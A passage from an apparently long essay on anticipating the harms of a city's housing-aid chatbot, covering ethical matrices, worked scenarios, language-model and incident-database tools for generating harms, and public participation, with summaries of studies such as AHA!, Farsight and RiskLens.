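| **Landlord** | Loses rent that the aid would have covered | Lets a flat to someone who can't pay | Waits for the rent while the tenant waits for an answer | Turns away the kinds of tenant the chatbot often refuses | Asks tenants for a screenshot as proof that they can pay |
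| **Applicant's children** | Change schools after an eviction | Move into a new flat and out again | Share one room while the family waits | Go without because of a parent's job or language | Interpret for their parents and learn about the debts |
| **Housing office** | Sees fewer applications and concludes that need has fallen | Processes hundreds of hopeless applications | Has no record of the people who gave up | Can't answer a discrimination complaint for lack of data | No longer hears what used to go wrong at the counter |

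Some of the entries are minor, and a few overlap. A team could easily miss the harm in the housing office's first cell without the grid. If the chatbot wrongly discourages a thousand eligible households, applications fall, the office underspends, and the council may reasonably cut next year's budget. In the landlord's last two cells, the landlord does the harm instead of suffering it. A strict team would move those entries to the rows for the people harmed, but the grid has no row for a tenant who never wanted aid.

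### When the chatbot works

In the first four columns, the chatbot departs from S₀, Kaplan's label for the scenario where everything goes as planned. In the last column, everything goes as planned, so the team has to compare the city after launch with the city as it is today, including the counter. Mepham and colleagues recommend this before-and-after comparison for the whole matrix.

A team that works only on accuracy makes the harms in the first two columns rarer but those in the last column more likely. If the chatbot often gave wrong answers, the city would have to keep the counter open to correct them. The better the chatbot does in tests, the stronger the case for closing the counter, and the more likely the 74-year-old tenant is to have nobody to ask.

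The case of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, shows how easily a team can misclassify this kind of harm. The charity ran a staffed helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. In May 2023 the charity closed the helpline, laid off the five paid employees who worked on it, and turned to a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa down the same month, after users posted screenshots of the chatbot's advice to diet.

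As a thought experiment, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presents an ethical matrix that the charity could have drawn up beforehand. Its rows are visitors to the website, visitors with eating disorders, practitioners, the charity and the company that built Tessa. It marks two dangers as grave: toxic advice to people with eating disorders, and a public failure that damages the charity's reputation. Either would have been a good reason to test Tessa more thoroughly. But the matrix has no row for the five employees, and it lists the saving on staff only as a benefit to the charity. It also omits what callers lost when people stopped answering the phone, which they would have lost even if Tessa had given excellent advice. The article does recommend recording benefits so that a replacement works at least as well as the old system, and a "works as intended" column would have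 prompted the charity to ask who had been getting those benefits from the helpline.

### From a cell to a scenario

The team might write full stories for only five or six cells, since thirty would take weeks and most would be dull. It could choose cells where the harm is hard to undo, where nobody would notice it, or where people in the room disagree about whether it is a harm. Some users of the matrix score each cell, but Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores "a serious misuse".

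Suppose someone has written "the chatbot could be biased" next to the column on groups. Few people would disagree with this, and a programmer can't do anything with it. To turn it into a scenario, the team says who is involved, in what situation, what the system does, which steps lead to harm, who would notice, and who could repair it. For the applicant with limited English, the invented result might be:

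| Part of the scenario | The carer's story |
|---|---|
| Who | A home carer who speaks Portuguese and rents a flat with her husband, their son and her husband's mother, who has no income |
| In what situation | The rent has just gone up. She uses the chatbot in Portuguese, on her phone, after a night shift. |
| What the system does | In English, the question about household size has a note telling people to count everyone who lives in the home. The Portuguese version has no note. She types "3", leaving out her mother-in-law. The chatbot applies the income limit for three people instead of four and says she does not appear to qualify. |
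| The steps to harm | She believes the answer and doesn't apply. The family pays the higher rent with a credit card. Five months later the card reaches its limit, and they move into one room of a cousin's flat. |
| Who would notice | At present, nobody. The log shows a correct answer for a household of three. A monthly comparison of refusals by language might reveal the problem. |
| Who could repair it | The person in charge of translations could add the note in an afternoon. Nobody could reach the families whom the chatbot has already refused, because the city keeps no contact details. |

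The full story also shows that the difference between the two languages arises when the carer decides what to type, before the chatbot replies. A data scientist told only that the chatbot is "biased" would probably enter the same household in English and in Portuguese and compare the replies. This test would miss the problem because the replies would match, since the chatbot treats a household of three identically in both languages.

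Other templates cover less. ORCAA, O'Neil's company, lists harms in sentences that begin "It would be a problem if" and then name a stakeholder. These sentences are quick to write and better than just saying "biased", but they leave out the steps between the product and the harm. *AI Safety*, from CASMI, a research centre on machine intelligence at Northwestern University, describes a workshop where people from medicine, law and journalism wrote short stories with a time and place, characters with goals, and events that lead to some impact. In one story, a man asks a clinic about a dark spot on his skin. The clinic's software was trained on images from a different kind of machine, so it classifies every spot as harmless, and an exhausted doctor agrees at once. Months later, a dermatologist recognises that the man has skin cancer.

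The clinic story is good because it explains both the fault in the software and why the human check failed. It also shows who noticed, but not who could have repaired the fault, which might be the clinic, the supplier or whoever bought the imaging machine. A product team needs that detail because it leads to the question of who is responsible for the problem.

### Failures of imagination

A team can fill in the whole template and still write only about people like itself. Boyarskaya and colleagues trace this problem to what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination, in which forecasters accept that something new is possible but picture too little of its future. Clarke distinguished these from failures of nerve, in which forecasters can't believe the new thing is possible. Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that people who work on AI now rarely lack nerve, since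 they expect AI to solve almost anything. The city's team, for example, might easily picture a chatbot that speaks forty languages but never picture a ten-year-old reading the chatbot's questions aloud to her father.

They think checklists are only a partial remedy because most are too general to reflect the differences between technologies. They suggest that teams vary three dimensions: the stakeholders, the system's affordances, and its use and response.

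To vary the stakeholders, the team looks beyond users to people the system ranks or describes, such as a professor on a ratings website. It also considers how vulnerable each person is and how much control they have. The carer's mother-in-law, whom the chatbot fails to count, never sees it and has the least control of anyone in the story.

Affordances are what a system lets people do. Suppose the chatbot let residents change an answer and try again. The carer might then discover that a household of four qualifies. But another resident might discover that adding an imaginary child changes the result from "no" to "yes", and be accused of fraud when a caseworker checks the form. By varying this affordance, the team learns that the same feature could fix one harm and cause another.

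Varying use and response means changing what the harm affects (such as a person's income or dignity), how it happens, and whether it comes from the process or the outcome. A harm may be immediate, or it may develop slowly by changing what someone believes. If the carer's household does earn too much and the chatbot correctly says so, she may conclude that the city has nothing for people like her and never ask about the heating grant she qualifies for.

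Boyarskaya and colleagues drew these dimensions from research on risk perception, fairness and decision-making. They didn't test whether teams find more harms when they vary the dimensions. The reason to do it anyway is that it takes a few minutes and sometimes produces a story like the one about the imaginary child.

### Grouping the harms and drawing the boundary

By now, the team has a full grid and half a dozen stories, and many of the harms have a common cause. Grouping them by victim would reproduce the rows. It is more useful to put together the harms that one change could reduce:

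- **Questions that don't fit people's lives.** The chatbot asks the cleaner for one month's pay, the carer for a number without a note, and a woman who sleeps on her sister's sofa for a rent she doesn't pay.
- **Nobody to ask.** This group includes the elderly tenant, the children who interpret, and the caseworkers who can no longer repair a form.
- **Refusals that leave no trace.** The carer never applies, so the office can't correct the mistake and may conclude that need has fallen.
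- **Other people's uses of the reply.** Landlords ask for screenshots, including from tenants who never wanted aid.

The team then decides which groups of harms belong in the project's problem space. It should take responsibility for the badly fitting questions, because it wrote them. It could also take on the missing traces, for example by letting residents leave a phone number, although the city would then hold more personal data. It can take partial responsibility for the screenshots by leaving names and dates off the reply, and refer the rest to whoever regulates landlords. The harms from having nobody to ask are the difficult group, because the finance director controls the counter and the team may lack the power to keep it open. But the project causes these harms as directly as any of the others. If the team leaves them out, it should write down who has taken them on, so that someone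 is responsible for them.

Schroeder and Palmer conclude that the matrix helps people find the facts relevant to these decisions but not weigh them. They reject counting the cells for and against a technology because one severe harm may matter more than several slight benefits. Ranking the principles in advance also fails, because people with different moral views would never agree on the order. They recommend an informed discussion among stakeholders, followed by a majority vote if necessary. For the city, this raises the question of public participation, because a vote among people who all work on the chatbot would prove little.

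A team can also draw the boundary by restricting the product. Boyarskaya and colleagues distinguish between allowing only listed uses and forbidding listed uses. The city could allow the chatbot to answer only people on fixed salaries, which would prevent the cleaner's wrong refusal. But she would then get no answer at all, because the city has no counter where she could ask instead. Her case would only move from the first column to the third.

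### When to stop

Running out of ideas is poor evidence that a team has found all of a product's possible harms, yet most teams stop at that point. In the *AI LEGO* experiment, each round lasted about 15 minutes and ended when the participant reported "thought exhaustion", whichever tool they were using. By then, participants had found about two harms with the document and between five and six with the full tool. Their exhaustion therefore depended heavily on the prompts in front of them.

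Completeness is no better as a goal. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from biased AI, has a formal version of the matrix in which each cell holds a set of harms from a fixed list:

dEM ∈ (2^H)^(K×M)

H is the list of harms, 2^H is the collection of all possible subsets of that list, K is the number of stakeholders and M is the number of columns. If the city used Microsoft's 39 kinds of harm as its list, its 30 cells would give 39 × 30 = 1,170 combinations to accept or rule out. At one minute each, that would take nineteen and a half hours, before the team had written any stories. Mepham and colleagues also quote workshop participants who complained that the matrix gives equal time to subjects of unequal importance.

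In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the centre's director, Kristian Hammond, objects to companies that say they can't anticipate everything and then don't try to anticipate anything. He suggests that they look at past incidents, change their assumptions about the business, and ask practitioners to write scenarios. These methods don't find every harm, but they make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't see one coming.

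A sensible rule for when the city can stop starts with the team spending a few minutes on every cell, and either writing something in it or noting why it is empty. The team then shows the grid and the stories to someone who took no part, such as a caseworker from another district. If the newcomer adds a scenario that would change the design, the team continues and later tries another newcomer. If two newcomers in a row add only variations, the team can stop for now. The number two is arbitrary, but the rule bases the decision on whether newcomers find scenarios that matter, rather than on how tired the team is.

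The team should repeat the exercise when the description changes. O'Neil's company keeps updating the matrix after launch because new groups and new concerns appear. If the city adds a language, lets landlords use the chatbot or closes the counter earlier than planned, some of the thirty cells will be out of date.

### How the grid limits what a team can find

A rule for when to stop won't help a team find a harm that has no cell in the matrix. The *Ethical Matrix Manual* describes the matrix's output as "totally dependent on what you put in", and the team chooses the rows and columns before it has thought about any harm in detail.

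The manual has two tests for giving a group its own row. The group should matter in its own right, and the technology should affect it differently from the others. The city's "applicant" row is too broad by the second test, because it combines a clerk who gets the right answer in two minutes with a 74-year-old who can't read the screen. O'Neil would split it, as she splits job applicants in *Algorithmic Stakeholders* when older or disabled candidates have concerns of their own. The woman on her sister's sofa, who never gets as far as an answer, may need a row too.

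The housing office may not pass the test of mattering in its own right, since it can lose money and reputation but not a home. Its row is worth including because some of its cells, such as the mistaken belief that need has fallen, describe problems that eventually harm residents. Including it risks letting harms to the organisation crowd out the others. In the Tessa matrix, one of the two grave dangers was to the charity's own reputation.

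The standard rows also have gaps. Schroeder and Palmer praise Mepham's matrix for including the cows but want to add future generations. A Norwegian group had already done so in 2001, in a matrix on the future of the fishing industry. After talking to fishermen, consumers and others, the group used seven rows instead of the usual four and replaced "autonomy" with "dignity".

Columns are harder to choose, and *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) lists choosing values for them among the method's most important difficulties. In *ECHO*, every column is a type of bias. That suits a study of bias, but it leaves no column for a chatbot that treats everyone alike and empties the counter. The city's five columns cover only answers about who qualifies, and residents will ask about other things. New York City's chatbot told users that landlords didn't have to accept tenants on rental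 assistance, though refusing them is illegal. The carer could lose a flat because of a wrong answer like that, and it fits none of the city's columns.

Adding a column for every such case would make the grid unusable. A quicker check is to keep the six rows and go through them again with Mepham's original columns of wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. That makes 18 cells, which should take no more than an hour. Under "applicant" and "autonomy", for instance, someone may think of a resident whom the chatbot correctly turns away without giving a reason. That case also falls under "works as intended" in the city's own grid, but the team could miss it there because it has been thinking about the counter.

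## Who or what should supply the scenarios?

A team that fills in an ethical matrix alone can record only what its members know or can imagine. The city's team could also ask a language model for scenarios, look up what has gone wrong with other AI systems, or ask residents. Researchers have tried all these sources, mostly in small studies and with language models that are now out of date. A model seems to be the cheapest way to lengthen a list of harms. Residents and caseworkers probably know more things that would change the design, but none of the studies below asked people about a particular product that was about to affect them.

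### The team on its own

Many people who build with AI don't think about harm unless someone asks them to. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing a prompt, but none of the six without it did. All ten worked for one company, so they may not be typical.

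The researchers later gave 42 employees ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Most began with ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary or a data leak. They said the hardest part was picturing how different people would use a product. A team that starts with software failures would probably miss the caseworkers' story, in which the software does not fail.

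The team's one advantage over every outside source is that it knows the product, so it has to write the description even if somebody else writes all the scenarios.

### Crowd workers and GPT-3

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a system that fills in an ethical matrix semi-automatically. They preferred a matrix to FMEA because it includes the people affected as well as the system. The user describes a planned use of AI, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, suggests stakeholders for the rows. Each column describes an error that is a false positive or a false negative, happens once or repeatedly, is severe or of unstated severity, and causes a named or unspecified kind of harm. These four two-way choices give 16 columns.

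The system then writes a vignette for every cell. A vignette is a short fictional situation that a reader judges or completes. These ones address the reader as "you", because crowd workers seemed to engage more with that wording in early trials. An invented vignette for the housing-aid chatbot might read:

> You are the child of someone who is applying for housing aid. The chatbot says that your family does not qualify, although it does. You may be harmed because …

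Three crowd workers finish the sentence, and GPT-3 finishes it three times.

The researchers tried this on five uses of AI: hiring, loan applications, disease diagnosis, moderating posts online, and monitoring messages at work. In the summer of 2022 they collected answers from 98 crowd workers in North America, which brought the total, including GPT-3's, to 4,113. They judged 7 per cent of the answers not meaningful, usually because they made no sense in context. Crowd workers had written almost two thirds of these, even though the researchers had already rejected and replaced about 40 per cent of the crowd's responses. Some of the rejected responses were gibberish, and some workers had finished the task in under five seconds. GPT-3 was already more reliable than cheap crowd work four years ago.

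To measure variety, the researchers sorted the answers into more than 50 kinds of harm and counted how many kinds each source had found for each stakeholder:

| Use of AI | Crowd only | GPT-3 only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring messages at work | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating posts online | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
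| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The last column overstates the benefit of combining the crowd with GPT-3, because it pools six answers for each vignette while the other two columns have three each. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would also have covered more kinds of harm than three, though the researchers didn't test how many more. GPT-3's answers dealt more with poor service, lost opportunities and damage to well-being, while the crowd's dealt more with legal trouble, lost reputations and demeaning portrayals of social groups. This difference was statistically significant for every use except hiring, where it was borderline. The gain probably comes partly from mixing people with a model and partly from collecting more answers.

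In most of the five uses, people and GPT-3 also described different kinds of harm when the vignette involved a wrong "yes" than when it involved a wrong "no", so the city has good reason to keep these as separate columns. Making the error severe or repeated had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect their wording was too subtle, since the only sign of repetition was a plural ("posts" instead of "a post"). The city could be blunter and write that the chatbot wrongly refuses every hotel cleaner in the city for a year.

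In the pilot tests, when a vignette left out what would happen with the AI's output, both crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote about ways someone might misuse the system instead of the harm that would follow. So for the monitoring system, the researchers had to add that it would notify the employee's manager.

Every vignette starts with an error by the AI, although Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that harm can also come from a system's intended use. The city could add a seventeenth column, "works as intended": "The chatbot answers every question correctly. You may be harmed because …"

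### From inventing harms to reviewing them

The researchers then showed the results to nine professionals who work on responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each listed harms for a use of AI and then browsed the collected answers for it. All nine pointed to sensible harms that they doubted they would have thought of. One hadn't considered the stress on the human moderators who deal with abusive posts, and said, "I should have thought about them". These are impressions the professionals gave in interviews of about 50 minutes, run by the people who built the tool. The researchers didn't count how many useful harms the nine had missed.

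Several of the nine also worried that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them. The study produced an average of 823 answers for each use of AI. At twenty seconds each, reading one set would take about four and a half hours, and most of the answers would be variations on a few dozen harms. One professional imagined telling an executive that a product had 700 legal issues. That count might win the lawyers a bigger budget, but it would include many repeats of the same problem.

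Far more capable models have replaced GPT-3, so the figures on nonsense and variety are mainly of historical interest. A model in late 2026 can read the city's whole matrix and write a fluent story for every cell. This probably makes reviewing harder, because a well-written story about an unlikely harm takes longer to reject than gibberish. A team could ask for only three scenarios per cell and require each to differ from the others in who is harmed or how.

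Two of the professionals wanted some indication of which harms were severe or worth fixing. Another objected to automatic severity scores because it is unclear whose values they would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues also advise caution here. The city's team could reasonably let a model group similar stories, but it should decide for itself whether losing a caseworker matters more than waiting a week for an answer.

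### Suggestions while someone is writing the prompt

The AHA! system produces its answers in one large batch. Farsight, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, makes suggestions while a person is still writing the prompt for an AI product. If a city programmer ran a draft prompt for the housing-aid chatbot, Farsight would respond in up to three steps:

- A symbol above the editor shows how many news reports in the AI Incident Database resemble the prompt. It turns more conspicuous as the number rises.
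- If the programmer clicks on the symbol, a sidebar lists the headlines of those reports. It also lists possible uses of the product, each with one harm, under the headings "intended", "high-stakes" and "misuse".
- If the programmer clicks again, a tree diagram opens. It branches from the product to uses, from each use to stakeholders, and from each stakeholder to harms. The programmer can edit or delete any branch, add new ones, and rate how severe a harm is.

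A language model writes the uses, stakeholders and harms. In the study, this was PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

The researchers tested whether people got better at thinking of harms for themselves. Each of the 42 Google employees first listed harms for the email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list harms for a classifier of toxic text. For this task, 14 people had Farsight, 14 had a Lite version without the tree, and 14 had a document that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with a published list of 20 categories of harm. Finally, they all spent up to ten minutes listing harms for an article summariser, again without help.

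People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and users of the Lite version named 3.00 more. The comparison group named an average of 0.14 fewer. Three people in that group did worse in the last task, and the researchers suspect the document had tired them out.

This is better evidence than interviews, because it includes a comparison group and measures what people can do without the tool. But it doesn't show that the language model caused the improvement. Farsight's suggestions were specific to the product and appeared on an interactive screen, while the document was general and static. A colleague suggesting uses one at a time might have had the same effect. The last task also immediately followed the middle one, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

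Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which tool each participant had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly for any group. Even if the averages really stayed the same, longer lists are useful. Someone who names six harms, two of them severe, and later names nine, three of them severe, has the same average but has found one more severe harm. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would harm a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real change in quality.

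The recordings show that all three kinds of help led more participants to start by considering who would use the product and what for. The full version of Farsight had the largest effect on whether they considered indirect stakeholders and what the researchers call cascading harms. These include harms that occur even when the product works as intended, such as students using a summariser to cheat. The Lite version shows only one direct stakeholder for each use, which may be why it had less effect on these measures. The Lite group had the larger increase in the number of harms, although the paper's discussion calls the full version more effective on every measure.

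Some of Farsight's suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, although a few participants found even these helpful. The tool also offered no advice on preventing the harms, which one participant said was "adding anxiety" because there was little they could do about what they had learned. Teams that use such a tool should therefore allow time to discuss what they could change.

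### Do ready-made lists replace a team's own thinking?

Some of the professionals who tried AHA! feared that teams would copy the generated harms into an impact assessment and never learn to think of any themselves. One preferred to show teams the list only after they had made their own, so that they couldn't just "check boxes." Others thought untrained teams needed the list first, because they would otherwise have nothing to start from. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the list mainly as a second check.

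The Farsight experiment counts somewhat against the fear, since people named more harms after they had seen generated ones. Participants also built on the suggestions. One saw that online moderators might use the toxicity classifier and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. Combining the two, this participant thought of a harm that hadn't been suggested, which was that moderators could get death threats from hate groups angry about censorship.

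But the participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher who had asked them to find as many harms as possible. The professionals were worried about a team with a deadline and nobody watching, for whom the quickest way to finish is to export the list. Neither the experiment nor the interviews tested this.

The city can avoid most of the risk if the team spends twenty minutes writing its own stories before anyone opens the model's list. The team then gets some practice and can see what the model added. If the fear is mistaken, the team loses only twenty minutes.

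### Records of past incidents

Nobody can dismiss a past incident as something that would never happen, as they can a story from a model. But it is hard to find an incident that resembles the product in a way that matters. Farsight picks reports whose text resembles the prompt, and participants rated this feature lower than its others. For a maths tutor, it returned articles about chatbots making things up, which some participants found too generic. Others didn't want to stop and read news articles.

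Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, published in November, try to match incidents more precisely. They collected 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products, and 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, described every product and incident by the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use, the scale and the intended users. For a given product, each incident then gets a relevance score between 0 and 1:

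score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text · sim + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature, and 0 if they don't. Each β is the feature's weight, sim measures how similar the two descriptions are, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178, and the way users interact with the system has the smallest of the eight, 0.489. An incident that would otherwise score 0.50 scores 0.76 if it matches on technology and 0.62 if it matches on the kind of interaction.

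To set the weights, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as logical coherence and practical implementability. They converted each pair's average rating into a target between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights through training until the scores came close to these targets. When a user enters a product, RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model explains why each might apply, writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product, and suggests precautions.

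In one example, the product was a digital wallet for storing receipts. RiskLens matched it with an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account information. A simpler method that compared only the text returned an incident about the images Adobe had used to train an image generator. The first match is more useful, although a wallet and a chatbot service seem to have little in common.

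The researchers compared the two methods on 50 products, and RiskLens's choice won 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 per cent. But the judge was GPT-4o, which had also supplied the training targets. Because RiskLens had learned to imitate GPT-4o's judgments of relevance, GPT-4o could be expected to favour its choices. One author also judged 50 of the comparisons, and a second checked those judgments. They agreed with GPT-4o in 86 per cent of cases, which is reassuring, but neither author was independent. RiskLens's win rate also measures only the choice of incident, not whether the scenario that the model then writes is plausible or useful.

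Twenty-one people, mostly graduate students and researchers familiar with AI, tried RiskLens for the paper. They drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all eleven questions, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, so the effect of RiskLens can't be separated from the effect of spending another hour on the plan. People also tend to think well of their own revisions. The comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant said that the first judgment had been "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident reports had provided reasons for it. The same person found one scenario disconnected from its incident, because the incident was a privacy violation while the scenario seemed to be about someone who had told an AI too much.

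Participants also pointed out that the eight features leave out things such as a country's laws, vulnerable groups and the safeguards a product already has. Tang and colleagues added thirteen features in response. The new version won 91.4 per cent of its comparisons with the simple method, up from 86.2 per cent. But GPT-4o judged the new version by new criteria, based on the same participants' comments, so the increase doesn't show that the matches improved by that much.

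The city can apply RiskLens's central idea without using RiskLens, by asking why an incident happened and whether the same conditions exist in its own project. The housing-aid chatbot can repeat the New York City chatbot's mistake about tenants on rental assistance if residents can type in open questions, but not if it only asks three questions and compares the replies with a table. The incident therefore gives the team a specific question for its programmers, even if the answer is that the risk doesn't apply.

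Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, a gap that better matching can't close. The home carer's case and the 74-year-old tenant's would probably never reach a database, because neither looks like a failure from outside. Records are likely to cover public failures, such as offensive replies and data leaks, better than cases where people go without what they need and don't complain. A search that finds no similar incident is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

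### Members of the public

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, give two reasons to ask people outside the field for scenarios. The first is that experts have biases, and people who develop an AI system tend to be too optimistic about it. The second is that ordinary users know how a technology would fit into their lives.

To collect that knowledge, they asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about the future effects of personal chatbots. The instructions explained what chatbots can and can't do. Each story had to include the same elements as those from CASMI's workshop and be at least 1,000 characters long, or roughly 170 words. The effects could be good or bad. The writers then explained why the effects mattered to them. The top tenth of the stories earned an extra $2. The explanations are the most useful part for a product team.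 If someone writes that a chatbot would take over their mother's doctor's appointments, the team needs the explanation to know whether the writer minds the mistakes it might make or the lost conversations.

The stories covered a wide range of effects, including some that mattered only to small groups. But a general story about chatbots rarely contains enough detail for developers to change a particular product. The bonus may also have encouraged people to write what they thought researchers would enjoy.

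A bigger problem now is that the stories may not come from people at all. The researchers told participants not to use AI, disabled pasting, and asked them to confirm that they had written the story themselves. The crowd workers in the AHA! study answered in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Anyone running an online survey today may be paying people for a language model's ideas, which would be cheaper to get from the model directly. In-person interviews are slower but mostly avoid this problem.

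*Particip-AI*, a larger survey by Mun, Jiang and colleagues from the same year, offers the clearest evidence that lay people raise different concerns. In it, 295 people in the United States each thought of a use for AI, either as it was then or as it might be in five to ten years. They described the use's benefits, then the harm it could do if it failed and if someone misused it. Next, they described who would gain and who would lose if nobody ever developed it. Finally, they decided whether it should exist.

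The participants raised harms that complement the experts' lists, including distrust of AI and of institutions, and they highlighted a need for regulation to protect mental health. Distrust of institutions matters to the city because a neighbour who hears that the chatbot wrongly refused the cleaner may stop trusting the housing office and stop opening its letters. No entry in the thirty cells covers this neighbour, who has never used the chatbot.

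People's views on what would happen if an AI use was not developed predicted their final decision better than their views on what would happen if it was. A team that looks only for harms from its product never asks what would happen without it. Without a chatbot, for example, a home carer who works nights and sleeps during the day may never get to the counter while it is open. She would be worse off if the city scrapped the project because of the elderly tenant's story, so the team should at least write her story too.

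The survey's participants picked their own uses of AI, which is a weakness for a product team. The researchers also coded only about a quarter of the written answers themselves and had GPT-4 sort the rest into their categories. Its agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to very good, depending on the question. This method is adequate for finding common themes, but it could put an unusual harm in a familiar category, so a team looking for unexpected harms would do better to read the answers.

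### Choosing harms from a list

In *ECHO*, from December 2025, lay people chose harms from a fixed list instead of describing them. The researchers gave 251 students at two European universities a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm. Each student then read two vignettes about a biased system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff, and chose up to two harms from the list. ChatGPT-4 did the same for every vignette, and the researchers pooled its choices with the students'.

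Most students picked damage to health for patients, and they often picked lost opportunities for job applicants. Less predictably, many thought the developers of a hiring system would lose control once the system was making decisions in place of people.

The students chose from a list that experts had written, so they couldn't raise anything the experts had missed. The list may also have misled some students, who chose "technology-facilitated violence" for vignettes that contained no violence. It is hard to know what they meant. If they had had to write a sentence, they would have explained the choice or noticed that it made no sense.

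The data are also limited. The paper mentions 40 vignettes when describing the design and 15 when analysing the results, and estimates about 16 responses for each. Only one of the eight combinations of stakeholder and field gave strong evidence that people expect different harms from different kinds of bias. That combination concerned groups of patients, and stereotyping was the most common choice for most kinds of bias. Four others passed only a lenient test. A product team could use a list like this to sort scenarios people have already described, but shouldn't use it to collect them.

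### The people who would be affected

Members of the public may not be the people a product would harm. In the AHA! study, only 15 per cent of the crowd workers who answered a question about it believed that AI had ever affected them badly. Most of *ECHO*'s participants were computer science students between 18 and 25, and they judged what would happen to patients, developers and hospitals. Some had no doubt been patients or applied for jobs, but few could have had experience of running a hospital.

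An online survey about the housing-aid chatbot would have the same problem. Kieslich and colleagues cite surveys in which people with low incomes and people from ethnic minorities, who may suffer most from AI, were the least likely to engage with it. The 74-year-old tenant can't get through a chat, so he won't complete an online survey either. The city should look for him at the counter, where he goes now, before the counter closes.

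These studies also paid their participants very different rates. Mun and colleagues paid members of the public $9.67 an hour, so the typical participant earned about $4 for 25 minutes. Wang and colleagues gave Google employees an average of $62 for 90 minutes, or about $41 an hour. Researchers have to pay enough to recruit people, and engineers are expensive. But if the city pays its consultants properly and gives the cleaner a $4 voucher, she may reasonably conclude that it doesn't much value what she knows.

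Taking part would also require the cleaner to give up an hour's work or sleep. To explain why her pay varies, she would have to disclose her income to the office that decides on her aid, and she might fear that the office would use it against her. Even some Google employees, who had nothing at stake, found it uncomfortable to think about harm, and it would probably be worse for a tenant who has already been through an eviction. The city could reduce these burdens by paying for travel and childcare, letting a tenants' association run the interviews, and promising in writing to keep what people say out of their files. It should also tell participants what it changed as a result, or admit that it changed nothing.

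Caseworkers are easier to reach, and they have seen hundreds of applications go wrong. They can't speak for residents on everything, because they never meet the people who don't come to the counter. They also have an interest in keeping the counter open, but the programmers have an interest in launching the chatbot, so this is no reason to exclude caseworkers.

### Keeping track of where each scenario came from

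The team could start with its own stories and the caseworkers', ask a model to fill the gaps in the matrix, and then search for incidents. Residents should join early enough to change the design, but they don't need to spend time on harms that a model can list in a minute. An interviewer could show them two or three stories, ask what is wrong with them, and then ask what the city has forgotten.

With four sources, the team can easily lose track of which stories have happened and which someone made up. Tang and colleagues recommend that tools keep documented events separate from generated possibilities. A table is enough for this. The invented one below also records what the team needs to find out next:

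| Scenario | Where it came from | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The cleaner types in a busy month's pay | A caseworker has seen this at the counter | How many applicants have irregular pay |
| Landlords ask tenants for a screenshot | A language model suggested it | Whether local landlords would want one |
| The chatbot gives wrong advice on tenants' rights | New York City's chatbot did this | Whether residents can type open questions |
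| The carer leaves her mother-in-law out of the household | A resident made this mistake in a trial | Whether other translations also lack the note |

A scenario's source shouldn't determine how seriously the team takes it. A model suggested that landlords could ask for screenshots, and a few phone calls might show that local landlords are already planning to. But the source does affect what the team can tell the finance director. The team has a reason to act now if its caseworkers see the problem every week, but a reason to make the phone calls first if the scenario came only from a model.

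## Does imagining a harm in detail improve a team's judgement?

Detailed stories about the housing-aid chatbot may help the team find harms, but they may also mislead it about how often those harms will happen. Psychologists have studied the effects of imagining events since the 1970s. People who imagine that a plan has already failed think of more reasons for the failure and trust the plan less. But imagining an event also makes it seem more likely, and added details can make a story more believable even though they reduce its probability.

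### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. The city's team would suppose that a tenant has lost her flat because of the chatbot and work out how it happened, rather than ask whether it might happen.

In *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), people who explained an event that had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who explained one that might happen. The paper attributes the difference more to certainty than to looking back in time. A team leader may therefore get as many reasons from the team with "she will lose her flat" as with "she has lost her flat", but fewer with "she could lose her flat".

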